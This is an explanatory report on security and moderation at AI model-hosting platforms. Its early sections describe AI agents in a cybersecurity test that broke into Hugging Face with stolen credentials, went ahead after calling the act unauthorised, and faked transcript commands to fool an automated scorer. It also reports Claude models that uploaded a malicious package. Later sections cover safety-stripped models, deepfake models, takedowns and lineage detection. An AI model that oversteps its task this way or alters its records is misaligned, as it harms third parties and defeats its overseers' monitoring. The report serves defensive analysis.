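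Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials and decode most of the encrypted commands. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of days.

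Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A provider that sees only attack commands has good reason to refuse. The better remedy is for the provider to know who is asking. Waizel points to programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security companies broader access, although Waizel's employer, Cato Networks, takes part in both and has an interest in promoting them. Lee thinks defenders should test an open-weight model before they need it, rather than rely on getting an exception.

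Lee's advice is more convincing for a company like Hugging Face. Approval would have stopped the refusals, but the company would still have had to send its logs, including credentials that the agents had stolen, to an outside provider. Hugging Face kept the data in-house by running the model itself.

The episode also complicates the case for keeping capable open-weight models off hosting platforms. GLM-5.2 is the direct predecessor of GLM-5.3, whose ability to attack web browsers is a good example of what such a restriction would aim to prevent. Hugging Face needed a model that could understand and discuss attacks, as an attacker would. If public repositories stopped distributing such a model, a large company could still obtain it privately, but a small one might not be able to.

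### Why the agents did it, and what they took

Hugging Face and the METR and Redwood researchers disagree about the agents' motive. In a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had what they took to be the right answer. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the flag for its own task.

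The agents did not think this would be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, searching Hugging Face mainly for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

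The evidence for this second account is stronger. Hugging Face could see that the agents targeted datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym, but either motive would explain that. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote before each action. OpenAI combines the two accounts in its summary. It says that looking up solutions was a primary driver of the incident, and that many agents carried on for days after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

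The disagreement suggests that an agent's actions may tell a hosting platform little about its purpose. Hugging Face had a record of about 17,600 actions, recovered with unusual care, and apparently still got the motive wrong. A platform that protected only the data it guessed an agent was looking for could easily protect the wrong data.

Transcripts released in August contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as hacking or cheating. One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," about attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. An agent on the message board then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly out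 of a general tendency to help the others.

The accounts of what the agents took are easier to reconcile. Hugging Face says that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which seem to be connected with the two tests, and that they also read some records of search queries. OpenAI describes individual thefts, including a 731 MB private file from one user's account and ten rows of a protected evaluation dataset. These could all belong to the five datasets. Either way, Lee understates what the agents took by saying, and attributing to Hugging Face, that they took no user data.

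The companies' accounts also start at different times, each where the company's own evidence begins. Hugging Face's starts at 02:28 UTC on July 9, with the first action it could recover. Wijk and colleagues start their main account with the message board on the evening of July 8, and OpenAI's goes back to notes that agents left in Artifactory in May.

### What the outside investigators could not check

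Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between July 7 and 13. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from some exceptions that they mark.

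They also could not question the research model that did most of the damage, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

Some transcripts were also unreliable because the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked commands. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Still, a developer cannot fully trust a record that its agent can alter. A hosting platform's logs can serve as a check if the agent has not taken control of the machines that keep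 them. Hugging Face checked the records it had recovered from the agents against its own logs.

OpenAI restricted the scope of the researchers' work, and this is the most important limit for judging detection. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how it conducted its own investigation, or how far the agents had penetrated either company. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from the two companies whose systems failed. For example, OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, which may well be true, but the outside researchers did not test it.

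### Agents that publish malware

In two other cases from 2026, agents uploaded something harmful to a public platform without breaking into it. In November, JFrog reported that an AI agent had published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, even though one of the uploads had triggered no warning.

This was much easier for Hugging Face to handle than the July attack because the harmful files were on its own site. It could stop further downloads without knowing who ran the agent or which model powered it. Tools for finding malicious files work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Speed may be the greater difficulty, because an agent can prepare and upload new versions far faster than a person can. A platform could try to slow agents down by limiting uploads from new accounts. Banning agents would be unreasonable, since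 many people now use them for ordinary work on the site.

In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this was one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

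An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may not try to hide, which should make it easier to catch. However, the package it uploads is just as dangerous to anyone who installs it. The operator of a software repository can't see the instructions that would explain the agent's mistake, so it has to judge the package by what the code does.

### How far the cases generalise

These three cases cannot show how often hosting platforms catch misbehaving agents, since they are public only because somebody noticed them and published an account. If a platform missed nine attacks for every one it caught, the public record could look the same. To estimate a detection rate, one would need to know the total number of attacks, perhaps by hiring testers to run agents against a platform without telling its security staff.

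The agents in July were also unusually conspicuous. They took thousands of actions in a few days, duplicated one another's work and left files in public repositories. A single agent that worked slowly and tried to avoid human attention would give a monitoring system far fewer signals to connect. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems as traps, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Such a trap could catch even a slow agent, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential. Hugging Face would be well placed to try this, since the July agents searched its public datasets for exposed credentials.

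These cases are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both running cybersecurity tests in which they asked their models to attack something. OpenAI had also removed safeguards and given many agents impossible tasks. But such tests will remain necessary, and other developers will soon have equally capable models, so hosting platforms cannot treat what happened in July as a one-off accident.

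The attack does show that inspecting uploads carries a security risk. The agents got in because Hugging Face's software automatically processes uploaded datasets, and a carefully built dataset could exploit that software. Any system that opens an upload to check it for malware, test its behaviour or search it for a backdoor gives attackers a similar opportunity. A platform that inspects more uploads therefore needs to do so on machines that hold no valuable credentials and are isolated from the rest of its network.

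## Does taking a model down contain it?

When a scan, a test or a complaint turns up a harmful model, the repository can warn people, make the model harder to reach or remove it. Removal deletes only the repository's own copy, so whether it contains the model depends on how many people already have it and how easily others can find or make another copy.

### From a warning label to a banned account

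The mildest measure is a warning label. Hugging Face marks some repositories "Not For All Audiences", but people who want the files can still download them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 safety-stripped language models on the site and found the label on only 16.52% of them.

A platform can also leave a model out of its search results, so that only people with a direct link find it. Gating is stricter, but if it only asks users to accept conditions, they can still get the model by clicking "accept". Gating's main value may be that the platform knows who downloaded the model and can warn them if it turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible with anonymous downloads.

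Disabling a repository stops all further downloads from it. Hugging Face did this in November 2026 with the five malicious repositories that Düzgün's scan had found. Banning the account is the strongest measure and can take down everything it has uploaded, but the amount of harmless material lost varies a lot. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI security company 10a Labs, describes two accounts that convert other people's models into formats for home computers. One had published 936 converted copies of safety-stripped models, about three-quarters of its output, before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. The other had 364 such copies among more than 26,000 models, so banning it would mostly affect people who use ordinary models.

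### How Hugging Face decides

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026. It bans unlawful content, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "created without explicit consent". It also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk of someone using it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

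Hugging Face may disable content and suspend or close accounts. According to ConductAtlas, a user who disagrees can complain to Hugging Face's legal address or go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company. Under the separate copyright procedure, if an uploader files a valid objection to a notice, the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action.

These rules leave a lot to the judgement of whoever handles a case. Hugging Face also depends heavily on users to report problems, and victims may not know how. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, how someone could notify the company that a tool on its site had produced intimate images of them without consent (Hassan, 2026).

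Hugging Face had no content policy when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. Gorwa and Veale recount that Delangue criticised the model but was at first willing to keep it online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the demonstration box and one-click deployment. The company then blocked the model, and one user objected that "a model is a tool", an argument people still make about safety-stripped models.

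Gorwa and Veale compare this with two other platforms. GitHub, where developers share code, had to write rules for hacking tools that defenders also use, and later had to deal with software for making deepfakes. Civitai, a marketplace for image-generating models, faced sexual images of real people and copyright infringement. They find that platforms have relied partly on licences, the terms on which a developer releases a model, and call this approach creative but potentially unsustainable.

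A later case supports their doubt. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of other software they relied on, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's rules. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the models of Joe Biden singing, which stayed up.

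### Safety-stripped models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. This figure includes only models with such tags, which may be why it is lower than the 11,598 from the year before.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other uploaders also continued to advertise models for cyberattacks. One said its model had produced working ransomware and programs that secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker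 why it had removed one model and left the others.

One possible reason is that the policy forbids models *designed* for attacks, and removing a model's refusals does not prove that purpose. If so, a name that mentions hacking is easy evidence to point to. But some of the models that stayed up had equally explicit descriptions. Even if Hugging Face enforced the rule consistently by reading names and descriptions, uploaders could comply by choosing blander ones without changing the models' weights.

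Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for stripping safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's article. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's own difficulty getting commercial models to analyse the July attack supports this.

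Woodward nevertheless thinks that the models attract criminals. Determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he thinks that is different from offering stripped models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the stripping technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like a middle way, in which researchers could customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

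Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended one of these models. They used a language model to classify the projects, and it labelled 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. Nobody checked its labels against human judgements. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the demand is nearly all for research, but they don't refute Weidmann, because the count leaves out researchers who run a model privately.

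Stripped models are also easy to replace after they are removed. People uploaded about 89 newly stripped models a month to Hugging Face before Weidmann released the program in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Stripping a model used to require some knowledge of how it works inside, but now takes a single command. Even if Hugging Face could delete every copy of a stripped model, anyone with the original weights could make another.

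### Models that make sexual deepfakes

The argument for removal is stronger when a model exists to make sexual images of a real person without their consent. Most such models are LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing image model depict a new subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mainly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000, 96% depicted women. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

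Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar count in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Of 221,304 items they surveyed on Civitai, 33,804 imitated real people. Civitai also ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, so it encouraged people to make them as well as hosting them.

On Hugging Face, removals have mostly followed press reports. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described an AI model that depicted an actress as a teenager and had been on the site for almost five months. Hugging Face later removed it. But in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts Transformer had reported the year before also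 still seemed to be there, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

### What happened after Civitai's ban

Civitai provides the best natural experiment on removal. It tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, and in May announced a ban on models of real people. Payment processors had pressured the company, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also mentions new regulations. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

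Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, which also gave other users time to save the models. Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to find and copy them, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models there under names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. People found them through a separate archive site, where they could enter a model's old name or its hash, a short code, calculated from the file, that identifies it exactly.

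Hugging Face therefore hosted the files but had little indication of what they were. 404 Media identified them using a list of deleted models and hashes from Wagner and Cetinic. 404 Media found no rule that clearly banned them, because Hugging Face's policy does not specifically mention models of real people. Some such models have defensible uses. For example, two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock.

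In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed such copying across eight sites and collected 23,947 image models that openly advertised something at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Most were sexual, and many copied protected characters, but only 935 imitated real people. A large group of models appeared on an archive site on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai's new rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

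Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models were "mirrored" across sites. They counted each copy as a separate model, so this is the share of entries that were themselves copies, most of them on the archive site, and not the share of harmful models that have a copy elsewhere. A more useful figure for judging removal is the 12% of the archive's models (997 of 8,318) that were still available there after Civitai had taken them down.

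Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to models that users shared on a 4chan board where people request fake nude images. Nearly all the sexual models came through one archive, and the original host had deleted 63.0% of those at least once. People presumably turn to an archive for what they cannot get elsewhere, which would explain why this share is so much higher than 12%. Neither number is a survival rate. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so their data excludes models that had vanished completely.

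The archive that Wang and colleagues studied also depends on Hugging Face. It mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and its instructions recommend Hugging Face for storing them. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of these repositories had an empty description or none, so a moderator who searched for suspicious words would miss them. Following the archive's links would be much more effective. Hugging Face could break thousands of those links by disabling those 942 repositories, at least until someone uploaded the files elsewhere.

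Copying of safety-stripped language models is similarly concentrated. Garcia and colleagues counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. They conclude that removing an original hardly reduces its availability, and that acting against the few busiest copiers would have more effect. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the number of copies and did not track availability after a removal.

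There seems to be no study of how long leaked or banned models survive on peer-to-peer networks, which have no operator who could take a file down. An estimate based only on websites will therefore miss some copies.

### How many copies survive

A rough estimate of the copies that remain after a repository removes a model is

surviving copies = downloads before removal × (1 − share deleted).

The five malicious repositories that Düzgün reported had 2,428 downloads. If each download were one copy, about 1,940 would remain after people deleted a fifth of them, or 1,214 after they deleted half. Nobody knows what share people deleted, and download counts are only a rough guide to the number of copies.

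The estimate also leaves out other platforms. The copy that Cornelißen found on Ollama had 173 downloads by November 29. Its hash matched the malicious file's, so it was the same file. Adding those downloads brings the total to 2,601, or about 2,080 surviving copies if people deleted a fifth. Ollama was still offering the model, so that number could grow.

The share of downloaded copies that people delete probably depends on the kind of model. People who learn that a file contains malware have good reason to delete it, so a platform that warned them might get rid of most copies, though this would not recover passwords the malware had already stolen. People who downloaded a model to make sexual images of a celebrity chose it for that purpose, so few will delete it just because a website has banned it.

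Speed matters in both cases. Suppose a model would eventually attract 10,000 downloads, and that interest fades so that a share 1 − e^(−*t*/14) of them happen within *t* days. About 95% then happen within six weeks, the typical period of interest in an open model. The table also assumes that people delete a fifth of their copies.

| When the platform removes the model | Downloads by then | Surviving copies |
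|---|---|---|
| After 3 days | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| After 2 weeks | 6,300 | 5,100 |
| After 6 weeks | 9,500 | 7,600 |
| After 5 months | 10,000 | 8,000 |

On these assumptions, a platform that acts within three days prevents about four-fifths of the downloads. One that waits about five months, as Hugging Face did in the case of the actress, prevents almost none. Removal prevents fewer downloads if people who arrive too late find the model elsewhere. Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, and the table suggests why. But platforms would have to recognise these models at upload, when a file called "Test model" may give very little indication of what it does.

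### What removal still achieves

Copies of a banned model can survive but be harder to get than before. Of at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted, 404 Media found about 5,000 on Hugging Face, or roughly a tenth. The share that survived was probably higher, since other copies may have been elsewhere and volunteers were still uploading more. Still, many of the deleted models were presumably obscure ones that nobody saved.

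Anyone who wanted one of the rescued models also had to know about the archive, which should deter people who would have tried such a model only because they came across it while browsing. Still, the archive that Wang and colleagues studied was evidently well used. Its models averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, although a few extremely popular models can raise an average like this, and the figures do not separate downloads before a ban from those after it.

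The best evidence that convenience matters comes from safety-stripped language models. Garcia and colleagues found that developers were starting about 30 GitHub projects a month with such models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in newly stripped models, around the time Ollama became an established way to install them. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of models was used in 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama offered it by default and developers could install it with one command.

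If developers choose what is easiest to install, removing a model from the most convenient platform should reduce its use, even if copies remain elsewhere. But Garcia and colleagues showed only that use and convenience grew together. They did not compare the number of new projects before and after a platform removed a popular model, which would be a direct test.

Removal works best on models that people use without downloading, as in Hugging Face's Spaces, where visitors need neither a powerful computer nor technical knowledge. For *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics tested popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026 by asking the models behind them to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine leading tools did so, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Of the requests AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and most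 of those sought to undress or sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

Disabling one of these Spaces ends its use immediately, because most visitors never had the weights. Some visitors would move to another service. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of their harmful image models available through a single commercial inference platform. But the platform's operator runs the models itself, so it could stop offering them just as quickly.

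For deepfakes, acting against these ready-to-run tools may now protect more people than deleting models of particular individuals. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board depicted people who were not celebrities. A celebrity has enough public photographs to train a LoRA, and replacing a deleted LoRA takes at least a little work. A classmate or colleague may have only one photograph online, but a general image or video model can now make a deepfake from that one photograph, so there is no model of that person for a platform to take down.

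## Can provenance records trace a model and its copies?

Cornelißen recognised the malicious file on Ollama by its hash, without downloading the model. Comparing hashes takes seconds and is practically never wrong, but it finds only exact copies. Quantizing the model or changing one character of its chat template would have completely changed the hash.

A platform needs more provenance metadata to find the other copies and descendants of a bad model. Provenance metadata records who made a model, what they made it from, and whether the files have changed since, with different records covering different parts.

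| Question | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this file? | Digital signature | Anyone can sign, so the user must know whose signature to expect |
| Has it changed? | Hash | Even a harmless change produces a new hash |
| What was it made from? | Model card and base-model tag | The uploader fills them in and may leave them blank |

### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for applying digital signatures to AI models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present as a way to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. It works like this:

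1. The developer's software calculates a hash for each of the model's files and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with the developer's secret key and saves the result in a small file next to the model.
3. A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. The user's software checks, with the developer's public key, that the secret key really signed the list.

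If someone alters a file, the third step fails. If they also replace the list to match, the fourth step fails. OpenSSF says its software can sign models of any format and size. Developers who don't want to manage a key can use Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an existing account, such as an email address.

Version 1.0 of the software came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, was an early user. It has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF helped to build a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for data and models, that signs models automatically during upload, so developers need not change how they work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), an industry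 paper, lists further standardisation as future work. There seem to be no published figures for how many models on Hugging Face are signed.

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key approved these exact files, which may still be dangerous. The Mir2k account, which added malicious chat templates days after uploading its models, could have signed both versions. A user who had kept the original hash would have noticed the change, but could not have told from the hash whether it was an attack or a routine correction.

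Automatic signing at upload has another weakness, which is that it presumably signs models for whoever is logged in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had real users' credentials, and an attacker with such credentials could upload a model and get a genuine signature for it. Developers are better protected if they sign the weights right after training, with a key kept away from the hosting account.

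Signatures also leave out what went into a model, which an AI bill of materials is meant to record. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion among the signing project's developers, ralphbean describes it as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies. The same signed format could hold this inventory and a separate record of how the developer built the model. But a signed inventory is only the developer's own statement, and many developers would have to leave parts of it blank or reveal data they now keep secret. Adoption figures for these inventories also seem to be missing.

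### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

When a model has no signature, people tend to judge it by its name. In autumn 2026, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The Russian security news site SecurityLab summarises the findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

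The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user allowed the repository's Python code to run, a script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed rival miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

By October 28 the repository had 28,412 downloads, although Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged the repository. According to Antipov, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not identify what the Python code would do.

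In a repository's address, only the part before the slash identifies an account. The uploader can choose anything for the rest and can just as easily copy a model card, as the makers of the fake OpenAI privacy filter did in May. A missing signature from Alibaba would have been a useful warning if Alibaba signed all its models and users expected it to. As long as most models are unsigned, users can learn almost nothing from a missing signature.

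Hashes might have helped with the clean-up. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny but a copy from another account was still available. If that copy was exact, a search for the removed script's hash would have found it, but an attacker can defeat such a search by adding a space to the script.

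A platform could also check that a repository's contents match its name. A program can immediately detect that a "model" has no weights. Comparing the weights with those of the real Qwen2 would be less useful in this case, because genuine test models of this size often contain random numbers and are used only to check that software runs.

### How much uploaders write down

Most uploaders say little about their models. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 ready-to-use models, drawn from the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9% had any documentation of how the developer had evaluated the model, and 2.2%, or about 10,000, had any documentation of its risks. The study excluded gated repositories whose files or history were private. Large companies often gate their releases, so the excluded models may be better documented.

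Among 7,902 open-source models with enough information for a closer look, developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to describe risks. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard, developers of higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks. So the models that attract the most attention don't necessarily have the best records.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name the model they came from. Some of the others have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch. The paper gives the share of models with no model card as over 50% in one place and over 60% in another, so that figure is approximate.

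*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps 1.86 million models using the same metadata and model cards, so its map has the same gaps. It also finds that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Someone who tried to identify a missing parent by looking for the most similar description could easily pick a sibling instead.

The tags that do exist can be wrong, because Hugging Face does not verify them. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found two models that seemed unrelated to their parents. One of the two, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, lists a model with a billion weights as its parent. Someone may have made it by cutting down that larger model, and the test can miss a relationship of this kind, so the tag may be correct.

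Other tags named a close relative of the likely parent. Eight models from one project listed Qwen3-1.7B, Alibaba's finished chat model, as their parent, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version it was made from. If Alibaba had introduced a fault while turning the base into the chat model, a recall that relied on tags would flag those eight models unnecessarily. A fault in the base would reach them in fewer steps than their tags suggest.

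### Working out descent from the weights

A platform can look for a model's ancestors without the uploader's help by comparing its weights with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from different random starting points have almost nothing in common, even if the models can do the same things.

The easiest test puts each model's weights in one long list and measures the cosine similarity of the two lists, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between the language model Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reads only about 100–300 MB of a 15 GB model, sampled from fixed positions, and combines this test with three others.

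It can also work out the recipe of a merge, a model that someone made by averaging the weights of several others. If *y* stands for the merged weights and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for those of the parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …,

where the shares *α* add up to 1. The parents usually come from one base model, *x*₀, and are nearly identical, which makes the shares hard to tell apart. Subtracting the base leaves only what each parent's fine-tuning changed:

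*y* − *x*₀ ≈ *α*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *α*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + ….

These changes differ much more than the full weights do. The maker of one merged model, Monarch-7B, had listed its parents' shares as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated them at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the investigator has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool attributed a 44% share to a grandparent.

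Models of different sizes need another method, because their lists of weights don't line up. Ritch's test, Spanner, describes what each layer does in terms of the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, and then measures how far the two sets of layers overlap. The distance *D* between models A and B comes from

cos *D* = overlap / √(*r*_A × *r*_B),

where *r* is the number of distinct layers in each model. Suppose someone deletes 4 of a model's 28 layers and leaves the rest alone. The overlap is 24, so cos *D* = 24 / √(28 × 24) ≈ 0.926 and *D* ≈ 0.39, which is what Ritch measured. Identical models have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1.57.

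Ritch also ran PhyloLM, an older test that compares models' replies to the same prompts. The table gives the median distance for each kind of relationship. The two tests use different scales, so distances are best compared with the figure for unrelated models at the bottom of the same column.

| Relationship between the two models | Distance by weights (Spanner) | Distance by outputs (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
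| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| Original and fine-tuned version | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Original and version with narrower layers | 1.056 | 2.843 |
| Original and version with long further training | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Teacher and student trained to imitate it | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated, same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
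| Unrelated, different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Ordinary compression, fine-tuning and merging barely affect the weight test, although each compression figure comes from a single pair of models. Long further training nearly erases the trace. Ritch shows why with two training runs of a small model, Pythia, that started from the same weights and used almost the same data. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.46 after 4,000 steps and to 1.55 by the end.

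The output test can still detect a relationship after long training, but it doesn't reliably separate descent from similarity, because it rates unrelated models from the same developer as more alike than a student and its teacher. Training a model to imitate a teacher's answers, called distillation, leaves no trace in the weights, so a platform needs both tests to detect both distilled models and models built from another model's weights.

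### How often these tests are wrong

The fairest comparison so far uses 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. Ritch reports how many related pairs each test finds when it may wrongly link at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, which allows no errors among 90. A test called AWM found all 60, and Spanner found 58. Two others that compare weights, HuRef and Trace, found 52 and 40. REEF, which compares activations, found 18. AWM's developers assembled the pairs, which may favour their test, and AWM can only compare models that split text into tokens in the same way.

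One of Spanner's two misses was a Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained at length to imitate bigger models. The other was probably an error in the benchmark, which researchers put together to test lineage tools. It lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an Nvidia model, but that model's own card lists a different parent.

On a larger set that Ritch assembled, with 83 documented parents and children, Spanner found 94.0% of the pairs and PhyloLM 61.5%, again with 1% false positives. Here they also had to separate unrelated models by the same developer, which is hard for a method based on outputs.

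Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool above all to avoid false accusations, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs, a result consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%. A practical reason for this caution is the kind of dispute that arose in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the internal patterns of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied copying, and people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

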